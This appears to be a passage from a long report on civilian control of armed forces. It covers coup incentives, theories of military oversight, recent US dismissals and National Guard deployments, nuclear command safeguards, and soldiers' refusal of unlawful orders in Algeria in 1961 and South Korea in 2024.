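Zhang Youxia's fall was the most surprising, because observers had long considered him Xi's closest military ally. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) quotes official documents accusing him and Liu of taking exceptionally large sums and also of having "formed cliques and factions". ABC News' *China elevates military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that the leadership promoted Zhang Shengmin, the commission's only remaining general, to the Politburo at the end of October. Zhang Shengmin made his career as a political officer.

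Sudduth's model suggests that such removals show Xi has little fear of a coup, since a ruler who can openly dismiss his most powerful general probably expects no effective resistance. Outsiders often read them as a sign that he does fear one. The corruption may also be real. But if Kim and Sudduth are right, Xi is weakening the collective leadership that gave unhappy insiders an alternative to force, and relying more on their inability to organise.

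The army has lost experienced commanders in the process, including Zhang Youxia, one of the few senior officers who had seen combat. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many senior posts. By early November new chiefs had emerged for the theatre commands, which would run a war in each region. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) had to identify them from their insignia and where they sat at a party meeting. None of the new chiefs has commanded in a major war, because China last fought one in 1979.

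## Civilian oversight in democracies

Officers in Sweden and Canada have not attempted a coup in living memory, though neither country has a palace guard to fight the army or commissars inside it. Most long-established democracies have a similar record, and they maintain it without severely weakening their own forces the way Saddam Hussein did.

The no-coup condition helps explain why. An officer who dislikes the government can wait for the next election. His rank, pay and pension rest on laws that outlast any one government, so he rarely faces ruin when the other party wins. He also expects that his troops would refuse an order to seize parliament, and that every other commander would refuse to join him. Suppose this puts his chance of success at 0.05, with V = 10 and F = 4 as before. A coup is then worth 0.5 − 3.8 = −3.3, so he stays loyal even if loyalty is worth nothing to him, and the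 government doesn't have to buy him off.

In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), the political scientist Samuel Finer traced that expectation to political culture. He argued that where the public is strongly attached to its civilian institutions, soldiers can lobby like anyone else, but few people would obey them as rulers. The argument is a little circular, because a democracy counts as established only after a long time without a coup. Chile looked established until 1973, and Gassebner and colleagues found no robust link between democracy as such and coup attempts. Wealth probably accounts for some of the difference too.

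A country can avoid coups and still have trouble controlling its army. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, notes that no military coup has ever interrupted civilian government in the United States, but that officers who dislike a policy can delay carrying it out. Much of the writing on civilian oversight in democracies is about these smaller failures.

### Autonomy or integration

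Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) proposed that civilians set the political aims and let officers run military matters, and that officers in return stay out of politics. Huntington called this *objective control*. He thought that officers with their own expertise, standards and career ladder would not want to govern and would serve any legitimate government. The alternative, *subjective control*, ties the army to one party, class or ethnic group. Examples include China's commissars and Siaka Stevens's recruitment of northerners in Sierra Leone.

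But military and political questions are hard to separate. In 1951 General MacArthur wanted to bomb bases in China to win the Korean War, while President Truman feared that doing so would start a much larger one. The sociologist Morris Janowitz started from this problem in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). As Brooks (2025) explains in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, Janowitz considered military decisions inherently political and wanted soldiers and civilians to make them together. He feared that an army cut off from society would come to want different things from the people it served.

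The United States has moved away from Janowitz's ideal of a military closely integrated with civilian society since it ended conscription in 1973. Veterans made up 18% of American adults in 1980 and make up about 6% now, according to Brooks. Half of all active-duty troops live in six Southern states, and service increasingly runs in families. Brooks also cites research suggesting that soldiers have come to see the military as morally superior to civilian society. Janowitz would have found these changes alarming, but the country has had no coup attempt in the fifty years since conscription ended, so close integration can't be essential for preventing one.

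Finer disagreed with Huntington, arguing that professional pride can itself motivate officers to intervene. Officers who are proud of serving the nation may decide that the current government is betraying it. They may also conclude that only soldiers are competent to judge how large the army should be, or refuse to act as the government's police. Huntington had treated the German officer corps before the First World War as a model of professionalism, yet by 1917 its leaders, Hindenburg and Ludendorff, were powerful enough to force out the chancellor. Huntington could answer that they had stopped behaving as professionals. Finer thought this answer made the theory true by definition, since any officer who meddled in politics would no longer count as a professional.

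Finer argued that skill and discipline were not enough to keep officers obedient unless they also believed that civilians had the right to decide. In April 1961, while he was writing, four retired French generals seized Algiers because President Charles de Gaulle was preparing to give up Algeria. The generals were highly professional soldiers with distinguished records, and many of their supporters felt bound in honour by promises they had made to Algerians who fought on the French side. The revolt collapsed within days.

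### Feaver's agency theory

Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) puts less weight on what officers believe. He treats civilians as employers and the military as an employee they can't fully monitor. An officer who disagrees with a policy can carry it out faithfully or evade it, for instance by working slowly, leaking to a newspaper, or inflating estimates of the troops an unwelcome operation would need. Feaver calls this evasion *shirking*, even when it takes effort.

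Suppose evasion is worth G to the officer. Civilians detect it with probability d, punish what they detect with probability s, and impose a penalty P. He evades if

G > d × s × P

Suppose an officer would gain 10 units from evading a civilian order. He has a 50% chance of being detected and, if detected, a 40% chance of receiving a punishment worth 40 units. His expected punishment is 8, less than his gain, so he evades. If closer monitoring raises the chance of detection to 70%, the expected punishment rises to 11.2 and he complies. The expected punishment equals his gain when the chance of detection is 62.5%.

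Because the terms multiply, strength in one can't always make up for weakness in another. If civilians punish only one in five of the evasions they discover, even perfect detection gives an expected penalty of just 8. Feaver uses this reasoning to explain President Bill Clinton's trouble with his generals. In 1993 Clinton wanted to let gay people serve openly. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Colin Powell, publicly opposed the change, and Clinton accepted a compromise that let them serve only if they kept their sexuality private. Clinton had avoided the Vietnam draft and was in a poor position to punish a popular general.

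Critics reply that most officers obey because they think they should, without calculating their chances. The formula can account for this through G, the officer's gain from evading an order. If he would be ashamed to evade it, G might be 6 instead of 10, and he complies without extra monitoring. Huntington, Janowitz and Finer were all in effect asking how to lower G, while Feaver's main interest is in monitoring and punishment. He also assumes that the government will survive to punish officers, so his model fits foot-dragging much better than a coup, which would remove that government.

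### The tools of oversight

Control over money is the oldest tool of civilian oversight. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the king to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and the American Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Generals therefore have to return regularly to justify their spending. This works only if the army has no other income. Myanmar's generals controlled large business conglomerates when they seized power in 2021, so parliament could not have cut off their funds. A president can sometimes get around the legislature's control too. After Congress refused to pay for most of his border wall in 2019, Donald Trump declared an emergency and redirected $3.6 billion to it from military construction.

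Legislators can also influence who commands. The US Senate confirms generals and admirals, and senators routinely ask nominees to promise to give Congress their honest opinion even when it differs from the president's. This gives Congress a source of information that the executive doesn't fully control. But a single senator can also block promotions, as Tommy Tuberville did in 2023 when he held up more than 400 for months in a dispute over abortion policy. The Senate has no vote when the president removes an officer from a post.

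*Inspectors general* investigate waste and misconduct inside government departments, making both more likely to be detected. They report to Congress as well as to the head of the department. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen of them, including the one at the Defense Department, without giving Congress the notice the law requires.

Courts and legal limits on using troops at home restrain civilian leaders as much as soldiers. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. The Insurrection Act provides a broad exception, but the law is much stricter at polling places. According to *Presidents Cannot Distort Laws To Justify Deploying Federal Forces*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, a president may send armed federal forces there only to "repel armed enemies". Judges were long reluctant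 to question a president's claim that an emergency existed. Maurer quotes the Supreme Court's 1827 ruling in *Martin v. Mott* that the law allowed no appeal from the president's judgment.

### Germany after 1945

West Germany designed its new army, the Bundeswehr, with the old one's history in mind. Between the wars, the German army had acted as a state within the state, and in 1934 its soldiers swore a personal oath to Hitler. When the Bundeswehr was created in 1955, its planners wanted soldiers to think of themselves as "citizens in uniform", an idea close to Morris Janowitz's argument that armed forces should stay integrated with civilian society. Soldiers kept the right to vote, stand for parliament and join a professional association, and they studied the constitution they were defending.

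The more unusual feature is a parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, who can inspect any unit unannounced. Any soldier can write to the commissioner without going through his superiors, which in Feaver's terms makes every soldier a possible monitor of his officers.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Armed missions abroad | Congress declares war, but presidents often act without a vote | The Bundestag, the elected chamber, must normally approve them in advance |
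| Use against an armed uprising at home | The president decides, under broad statutes | The constitution sets the conditions, and either chamber of parliament can end the deployment |
| Complaints from soldiers | Inspectors general and members of Congress | Parliamentary commissioner, as well as the military's own procedures |
| Removing top officers | The president can remove them from their posts | The government can retire generals at any time |

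Germany's rules on deployment abroad come largely from a 1994 judgment of its Constitutional Court. German ministers can remove generals almost as freely as an American president can. In 2009 the country's top soldier, Wolfgang Schneiderhan, lost his job over the ministry's handling of an airstrike that killed civilians near Kunduz, Afghanistan. The two countries differ mainly in how the head of government can use troops. A chancellor who wanted to send soldiers into a city over the objections of its state government would quickly face constitutional obstacles.

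Neither country has had a military coup attempt since 1945, so their records can't show which system prevents coups better. West Germany's army also spent its first decades under close NATO supervision, with hundreds of thousands of allied troops stationed nearby, and would probably not have attempted a coup even under looser rules.

### Dismissals in the United States since 2025

In February 2025 Trump fired General CQ Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, 16 months into a four-year term. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the head of the navy and the second-in-command of the air force at about the same time. *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (Scribner, 2026) lists many more. They include the army's chief of staff, General Randy George, whom Hegseth reportedly told to step down in April 2026, a few weeks into the war with Iran. The administration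 also replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force, who advise commanders on what is legal.

The total depends on who counts. CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* puts it at no fewer than 20, including civilian officials and people who resigned. Hegseth is also shrinking the top ranks as a whole. According to ABC News' *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026), he ordered a 20% cut to roughly 800 general and admiral posts by 1 January 2027, which would remove about 160. A month before the deadline, his office and the services would not say whether they were meeting it, as Myers (2026) reported in *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?*

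Hegseth calls the cuts "accountability and long overdue" and says the senior ranks are bloated. Kori Schake, a defence scholar at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, makes a more general case for the president's right to fire people. *Avoiding Praetorianism in Civil-Military Relations* (Schake, 2025) proposes two tests of civilian control: whether the president can fire any officer, and whether the military will carry out policies it dislikes. She says the United States passed both and that Barack Obama relieved nearly as many senior officers, but she was writing in June 2025, before many of the later removals.

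Critics object mainly to the reasons for the firings. NPR's *Leaning into culture war flashpoints, Hegseth says he has transformed U.S. military* (2026) describes bipartisan criticism of the firings and of Hegseth's interference with promotion boards. Many of the best-known firings were of Black or female officers with excellent records, and came without explanation. Some members of Congress call the firings a purge. Brooks concedes that "the civilians are most assuredly controlling the military", but thinks the lesson for officers is that displeasing the president ends careers. In Huntington's terms, this would be a move from objective to subjective control.

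Feaver's formula shows why the reasons for firing officers matter. Firing an officer for a proven leak makes other officers less likely to leak. *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information* (Stewart, 2026) reports that the Pentagon fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia in October 2026 over an accusation of leaking. If officers also face a one-in-five chance of dismissal however well they obey, an officer who complies has an expected loss of 0.2 × 40 = 8. If he evades, with detection at 0.7, his overall chance of punishment is 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.424, for an expected loss of 16.96. Evading now adds only 8.96 to his expected loss, down from 11.2, so he evades again. Arbitrary firings may therefore produce less obedience than they seem to, and they discourage the frank advice that civilians need.

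The dismissals are unlikely to provoke a coup, even though purges often precede coups elsewhere. Dismissed American generals know that no troops would follow them against the government.

### Troops in American cities

In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids, President Trump took control of part of California's National Guard and sent it to Los Angeles, along with some Marines. The Guard is a part-time force that normally answers to the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, who objected. The statute Trump relied on lets a president take control of the Guard only if there is an invasion or rebellion, or the danger of either, or if the president cannot enforce federal law "with the regular forces".

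The Guard deployed on 8 June, and California sued the next day. On 12 June the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) held that none of the conditions applied. A week later an appeals court let the deployment continue, finding that Trump had probably acted lawfully. However, it rejected the idea that courts could not review his decision (JURIST, *US appeals court allows Trump to keep National Guard deployed in California*, 2025).

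In December 2025, the Supreme Court took a narrower view of the president's power, finding by six votes to three that Trump probably lacked authority to use the Guard in Chicago, according to Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*. The court read "regular forces" as probably meaning the regular military, according to Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment* (2025). On that reading, a president can't call up the Guard merely because immigration officers need help. The ruling was an emergency order that did not settle the case, but the Los Angeles deployment ended soon afterwards.

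On 23 October 2026 a divided appeals court ruled that the Los Angeles deployment had probably been illegal after all. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, welcomes the decision for giving the president only limited deference and defining "rebellion" narrowly. The ruling came more than sixteen months after the troops arrived and most of a year after they left, too late to help the people who had lived with the deployment. It may still restrain the next president who considers a similar order.

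Washington, D.C., is different because it isn't a state. Trump sent the Guard there in August 2025, and the force peaked at about 5,000 the following summer. ABC News' *Appeals court will hear arguments on National Guard deployment in nation's capital* (2026) reports that a judge found the deployment illegal in November 2025, but an appeals court let it continue because the president may have a "unique power" in the capital. That court took up the case in October 2026, and the deployment is scheduled to last until January 2029. The administration credits the troops with reducing crime. City officials reply that crime was already falling and that soldiers on patrol have come to seem normal.

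In all these cases the soldiers obeyed the civilians in charge, so the deployments pass Schake's tests. Maurer thinks those tests don't cover the opposite danger, that elected leaders will use an obedient army against the public's rights. He proposes a law protecting senior officers who defy such orders in narrow circumstances. Schake would leave the matter to courts and legislatures, because an army that judges which lawful orders are bad for democracy is already taking part in politics. Her objection is serious, but her alternative can be slow, as it was in the Los Angeles case.

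### Coercion without soldiers

Brooks thinks the debate has become too narrow. Civilian control mattered so much to the framers of the American Constitution because armies had a near-monopoly on large-scale coercion, which she argues they have since lost. Hackers can shut down a fuel pipeline, and AI-generated disinformation can influence voters or frighten them. The people who do these things need not be soldiers, so overseeing generals does nothing to stop them.

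Brooks's main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, the small team that Elon Musk led at the start of Trump's second term. It took over payroll, personnel and data systems across the federal government. Within weeks it had put thousands of employees on leave and frozen billions of dollars in spending. Officials who had resisted Trump in his first term now mostly complied, in her words "without a shot fired".

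The example supports her claim that an elected government can overpower its own institutions without using the army, but it is weaker evidence that force has become less important. Musk's team could lock officials out of their offices because the president had authorised it and because guards and police would have removed anyone who refused to leave. Without that backing, a group with the same computer skills would have been committing a crime. In poorer countries with weaker institutions, armed soldiers still decide who governs, as they did in all eleven successful coups since 2020.

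Brooks's point about Musk's satellite company is harder to answer, because Musk could deny an army a service it needed to fight, though he held no military rank and no legislature had confirmed him. The American and Ukrainian militaries both rely on Starlink for some of their communications. Musk declined to provide the service in Crimea for a planned Ukrainian attack on a Russian target.

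## Chains of command and shared authority over force

Musk could withhold a service that an army needed, but he could not order soldiers to move because he was not in the *chain of command*, the line of authority through which military orders pass. How much one person can do with an army depends partly on how many others have to pass an order along and on which powerful people are outside the chain.

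### From the president to a firing unit

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the legal chain of command for American military operations runs from the president to the defence secretary and then to a *combatant commander*, a four-star officer who directs units from several services. If a president wanted to bomb a target in the Middle East, that officer would be the head of Central Command, who sets the chain below him. The order would probably go through his air force headquarters to a squadron and its crews.

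| Who | Part in the order | Power to question or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| President | Issues it | Can withdraw it |
| Defence secretary | Passes it to the combatant commander | Can object or resign, but the president can replace him |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Advises, and may relay the order | Can object, but can't countermand it |
| Combatant commander | Turns it into orders for particular units | Can ask questions and must refuse an illegal order, but the president can replace him |
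| Squadron and crews | Carry it out | Must refuse an illegal order, but may know little about the reasons for it |
| Heads of the army, navy and air force | None, beyond supplying trained units | Can object, but have no command over the operation |
| Congress | None | Can cut off money or change the law, usually too slowly to stop a single strike |
| Courts | None | Can block some deployments once somebody sues |

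A commander who refuses a president's order can delay it but can't veto it. At a 2017 hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, a senator asked Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, what a president could do if a commander thought an order was illegal. McKeon said the president could have the defence secretary repeat the order and, if that failed, would have to replace either the secretary or the commander. He added that this would be a real constitutional crisis.

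The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the most senior US military officer, but by design he can't command troops. After the Second World War, President Truman wanted the services to work together more closely, while others feared that a unified military would be too powerful for civilians to control. The compromise was a committee of service chiefs that advises the president but has no command authority.

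A separate chain for the services runs from the defence secretary to the civilian secretaries of the army, navy and air force. The services recruit, train and equip the troops, and most of the money for operations passes through them. A combatant commander therefore leads forces that other people pay and promote. Congress can change the whole structure, and a Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would add a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command.

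### Splitting command

When authority is divided, anyone with an illegal plan has to win over more people. If a plan needs four officials, each of whom would refuse with probability 0.3, it gets through 24% of the time (0.7⁴), compared with 70% if it needs only one of them. Lawful orders also fail more often. If each official has a 5% chance of being unreachable or refusing by mistake, a lawful order that needs all four fails about 19% of the time, instead of 5% with one. The added protection also depends on the officials deciding independently. If three of them copy the first, requiring four approvals gives no more protection than requiring one.

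A coup can stall when its troops need transport from a service that does not join it. In July 1936 General Francisco Franco took command of Spain's best troops, the Army of Africa, in Morocco. But sailors had overpowered rebel officers on much of the fleet and kept the ships loyal to the government, so Franco could not move most of his men to the mainland until Germany and Italy sent him aircraft. The split helped prevent a quick coup, but a three-year civil war followed.

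Governments can also separate troops from their ammunition. Egyptian rules barred live ammunition from the military parade of October 1981, but Lieutenant Khalid Islambouli smuggled some in, and he and his accomplices killed President Anwar Sadat on the reviewing stand. The United States goes further with its nuclear weapons. A separate agency in the Department of Energy designs and builds them and transports them to and from the military, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*.

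A *countersignature* rule makes an order invalid until a second official signs it. The US Congress, which distrusted President Andrew Johnson, passed a similar rule in 1867. It required him to send all military orders through the army's top general, Ulysses Grant, and barred him from removing Grant without the Senate's consent. The limit on removal is important because a leader who can replace the second official can choose one who will sign. Germany's constitution of 1919 required the chancellor or a minister to countersign the president's military orders, but it let the president choose the chancellor. In July 1932 President Paul von Hindenburg removed the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state, and put Berlin under military rule. Franz von Papen, whom Hindenburg had made chancellor seven weeks earlier, countersigned the orders.

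A coup plotter most needs the forces near the capital, and in the United States command over them is unusually divided. The president commands the National Guard of Washington, D.C., but the Guards of neighbouring Maryland and Virginia normally answer to their governors. On 6 January 2021 the D.C. Guard's commander, General William Walker, needed approval from the army's civilian leadership before he could send troops to the Capitol. By his account, he waited three hours and 19 minutes for it while rioters were inside the building. The same rule would also slow a general who wanted to send troops there for his own purposes.

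### A clear chain works for whoever holds it

Divided command can be disastrous in war. Some observers blamed it for the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 and for problems with the Marines' deployment to Beirut in 1983, because it was unclear whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge. Congress put the combatant commanders in charge with the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986.

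A chain of command that carries orders quickly and without argument will do so for anyone who gains control of the top. The German plotters of July 1944 relied on this. The army already had an official plan, Valkyrie, for using its reserve forces against an uprising inside Germany. After a bomb exploded at Hitler's headquarters, the plotters sent out the Valkyrie orders as if they were the lawful authorities. Major Otto Remer, who commanded a guard battalion in Berlin, was not part of the plot, but he sealed off the government quarter when his superior ordered him to. That evening the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, put him on the telephone to Hitler, who ordered him to crush the revolt, and Remer obeyed.

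Chile's army changed sides in much the same way after Pinochet replaced General Prats as its commander in 1973. Soldiers' obedience to whoever holds the top command is probably part of why coups led by top commanders succeed so often.

### Always and never

Governments have built limits on command into nuclear weapons more than into any other equipment. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and never at any other time. Feaver (2017), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, calls this a dilemma, because measures that help with "always" tend to hurt "never". For example, giving more officers the power to launch makes it harder for an enemy to paralyse the arsenal with a first strike, but it also means more people could launch by mistake.

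Short warning times make the problem worse. The Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine would take less. Some analysts think a president would have under ten minutes to decide whether to fire back before the attack landed.

The "never" requirement covers accidents as well as disobedience. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One bomb went through most of its arming steps on the way down, according to documents released by the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtains declassified records. A switch set to "safe" kept it from exploding. The Pentagon now requires the chance of a premature nuclear explosion in normal conditions to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's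 lifetime.

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver distinguished two ways to control nuclear weapons. Under *assertive control*, civilian leaders keep the power to use the weapons, which helps ensure that they are never used without authorisation. Under *delegative control*, civilian leaders trust commanders with that power, which helps ensure that the weapons can always be used when ordered. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) warns that some countries may switch between the two as a crisis develops, which would change the risk of unauthorised use.

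Early in the missile age, the United States delegated a good deal of authority over nuclear weapons. President Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use them in an emergency, in instructions that the National Security Archive (2001) published after their declassification. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), in 1956 he let air defence units fire nuclear weapons at bombers attacking American territory, and in 1959 he let certain commanders answer a major attack if they could not reach him in time. In 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian attack "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" (Knight-Boyle, 2025).

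Until 1968, US standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, whichever country was responsible. President Lyndon Johnson changed the orders on the unanimous advice of his advisers. The last formal delegation of authority to use nuclear weapons, to the air defence command, apparently ended in 1992. Better warning systems and communications helped end the practice, since a president who can be sure of getting an order through has less need to delegate authority in advance.

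### The two-person rule and coded locks

A *two-person rule* is the simplest form of *multi-party authorisation*, which requires several people to approve an action before it can happen. At least two screened people must be present whenever anyone is with an American nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the engineering of these weapons, recommended such a rule in 1961. If one officer in a thousand were willing to misuse a weapon, both members of a random pair would be willing only one time in a million, but the chance would be much higher if the two had sought each other out.

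A *permissive action link* is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those that American forces would fire. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do: stop a single psychotic, satisfy the legal and political requirements for American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and make a stolen weapon useless. He thought existing safeguards already dealt at least partly with the risk of a single psychotic. Making a stolen weapon useless was not possible until engineers could make it destroy itself when thieves tried to bypass the lock. Some American weapons now damage their own critical parts if they detect tampering.

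Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the codes, even the American officer guarding the weapon, which would then be as ready to fire as it had been without a lock. So the same device can support assertive or delegative control, depending on who knows the code. The navy relied for decades on the crews of its submarines, which may lose contact with the outside world. Knight-Boyle reports that the Pentagon did not completely remove the crews' technical ability to launch without an outside code until 1997.

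People can also defeat equipment meant to restrict the use of weapons. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which subordinates who find a restriction too tight invent ways around it that their superiors don't know about. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the air force had once set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force denies this.

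| Threat | Do the two-person rule and coded locks stop it? |
|---|---|
| One unstable or disloyal person with access to a weapon | Very probably |
| A commander who wants to fire without orders | Yes, if somebody outside his unit holds the code |
| Theft by an organised group | They delay the thieves, and some weapons can disable themselves |
| A genuine order based on a false warning | No |
| An unlawful order from the president | No |

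### When the order comes from the president

These checks all test whether an order is authentic, not whether it is lawful. The president identifies himself to a command centre, which can send a coded message to the forces within about a minute. The crews check that the message is real, but they cannot know why he gave the order. As Senator Tom Udall observed at the 2017 hearing, the president is the only exception to the two-person rule.

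Near the bottom of the chain of command, the system is built to launch even if some crews refuse. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and any two crews can launch them. If each crew independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the launch would still go ahead 81% of the time.

Any real resistance would have to come from senior officers before the message went out. Feaver told the senators that a president would decide alone and quickly if the military woke him to report incoming missiles, but if he woke the military in a rage and demanded a strike, he would need the cooperation of many people with time to ask questions. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, said he would have refused an illegal order. If he had doubts about an order, he would have told the president that he wasn't ready to proceed. When a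 senator asked what would happen then, Kehler replied, "I do not know exactly."

The Congressional Research Service expects such questions to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. That seems right if the president can be persuaded, but one who won't listen could still find a new commander, as McKeon said.

Officials have twice tried to improvise a check on the president's power to order a nuclear strike. In 1974 Defence Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to consult him or the secretary of state before acting on a nuclear order. After the Capitol riot in January 2021, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Mark Milley, told officers to call him if they received such an order. Knight-Boyle notes that nobody would have been obliged to comply with either instruction. Milley's was also a problem because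 the chairman has no command authority, and because a general able to block presidential orders could block good ones as well as bad.

Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed that, unless the country is under attack, the defence secretary should have to certify that a nuclear launch order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal. Knight-Boyle objects that this would give unelected officials a veto and start arguments over what counts as an attack. She also objects to any two-person control because the second person might be dead or unreachable in a crisis, but that has little force against a rule that applies only when the country is not under attack. A harder problem is that the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them, so a determined president could look for replacements willing to certify the order.

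## Soldiers who refuse orders

A president who finds officials willing to certify an illegal order still needs soldiers to carry it out. Soldiers' refusal also matters when their commanders have rebelled, because refusing those commanders means obeying the government. When an elected leader is the one breaking the law, however, a soldier who refuses has the whole chain of command against him.

### Algiers, 1961

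The French generals' revolt against giving up Algeria began on the night of 21 April 1961, when Foreign Legion paratroopers seized Algiers for General Maurice Challe and his fellow plotters. They arrested the army's commander there and the government's chief representative. But the plotters controlled only a few regiments, while France had more than 400,000 troops in Algeria, most of them conscripts. Many senior officers waited to see who would win.

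On the evening of 23 April, President de Gaulle appeared on television in uniform and forbade soldiers to obey any of the plotters' orders. Conscripts across Algeria heard him on their transistor radios. Many then stayed in barracks or did as little as possible, while others sabotaged vehicles and radio links or locked up officers who supported the coup. Air force crews flew transport planes to France, out of the plotters' reach. Challe surrendered on 26 April, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

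The conscripts had a fairly easy choice, because few of them wanted to stay in Algeria and the president himself had ordered them to disobey. His broadcast also created common knowledge, as King Juan Carlos's did in Spain twenty years later. It is hard to say how much the conscripts achieved on their own, because several generals whose support Challe needed had already refused to join him.

### What the law requires

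When the head of government gives an illegal order, no higher commander can tell soldiers to ignore it, so they have to judge it themselves. Military law generally requires soldiers to obey lawful orders and to refuse *manifestly unlawful* ones, which are so plainly illegal that any soldier should recognise them. The usual example is an order to shoot prisoners.

American law presumes that an order is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it takes the risk of being wrong. At a court-martial, the judge decides whether the order was legal. In *(Un)Lawful Orders*, Ghiotto cites a soldier who refused an anthrax vaccination because he thought the order illegal. The court disagreed and gave him thirty days' confinement, demotion to the lowest rank and a bad-conduct discharge.

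A soldier can also commit a crime by obeying an order. One who kills a prisoner on command can use the order as a defence only if he did not know it was unlawful and "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would not have known either. But Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, points out that American military law does not define an unlawful order exactly or make obeying one an offence in itself. He wants Congress to define the term and to punish both giving and obeying such orders.

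A simple example shows why soldiers mostly obey when they are unsure whether an order is legal. Suppose a soldier thinks there is a probability u that a court would find his order illegal. If he refuses a lawful order, he is certain to receive a penalty of 4 units. The penalty for obeying an illegal order is 20 units, but prosecutors pursue only one such case in ten. His expected penalty is therefore 4(1 − u) for refusing and 2u for obeying, so he refuses only if u is above two thirds. If prosecutors pursued half of these cases, the expected penalty for obeying would rise to 10u and the threshold would fall to about 0.29.

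A president can also make an illegal order look lawful. Ghiotto discusses a hypothetical case from a 2024 Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders SEAL Team 6, a navy commando unit, to kill his political rival. Such a president would probably try to justify the order first, perhaps by invoking the Insurrection Act, declaring that the rival was behind an insurgency and getting government lawyers to approve the killing. Few officers are trained to recognize that such an order is still illegal, and Ghiotto fears that the military could lead a president's coup instead of stopping it.

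### South Korea, December 2024

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television and sent troops to the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. By this report's definition, this was an attempted self-coup. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the assembly's 300 members demands it, so the troops had to stop the members from voting.

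Military flights over Seoul needed approval from Colonel Kim Moon-sang, the operations chief of the Capital Defense Command. Starting at 22:46, he refused three times to let the martial law force's helicopters through because nobody would tell him clearly what they were for. The helicopters did not reach the assembly until 23:40, according to I-CONnect's *The professional duty to resist unlawful orders*. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring the lawmakers out of the assembly building. He told his troops to wait and not to cross the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the assembly stands.

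Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?* describes this kind of delay as a middle course for officers who did not want to defy their superiors or violate democratic principles. The Korea Times (2024) reported that other soldiers, who went to the National Election Commission to seize its servers, stalled by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store. A member of parliament said that no server left the building because of their passive resistance. In *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders*, Lee and Kim write that several officers also reportedly turned down posts in the martial law headquarters because they were about to leave the army.

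Many soldiers did obey. Colonel Kim Hyun-tae led an armed special forces unit to the assembly. 최 (2026), in *[속보] 법원, '국회 봉쇄' 혐의 전 707단장 '징역 12년' 선고* reports that he was charged with breaking windows to get in and then trying to reach the main chamber and cut off the power. Bizhankook, a Korean news site, writes that the counterintelligence troops resisted almost to the point of insubordination, while the intelligence command's personnel failed to stand up to unjust orders.

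At 01:02 the assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, according to Prospect's *How ordinary people stopped a coup in South Korea*. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) reports that 18 of the 190 belonged to the president's own party. If the soldiers had kept out 40 more members, the motion would have fallen one vote short.

The troops withdrew soon after the vote, and the cabinet lifted martial law before dawn. Civilians who blocked the soldiers' way deserve much of the credit, and so do the officers who stalled. They had to delay for only about two and a half hours. After the vote, a soldier could leave the assembly without deciding for himself what the constitution meant, much as de Gaulle's speech had settled the matter for the conscripts in Algeria.

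### The trials

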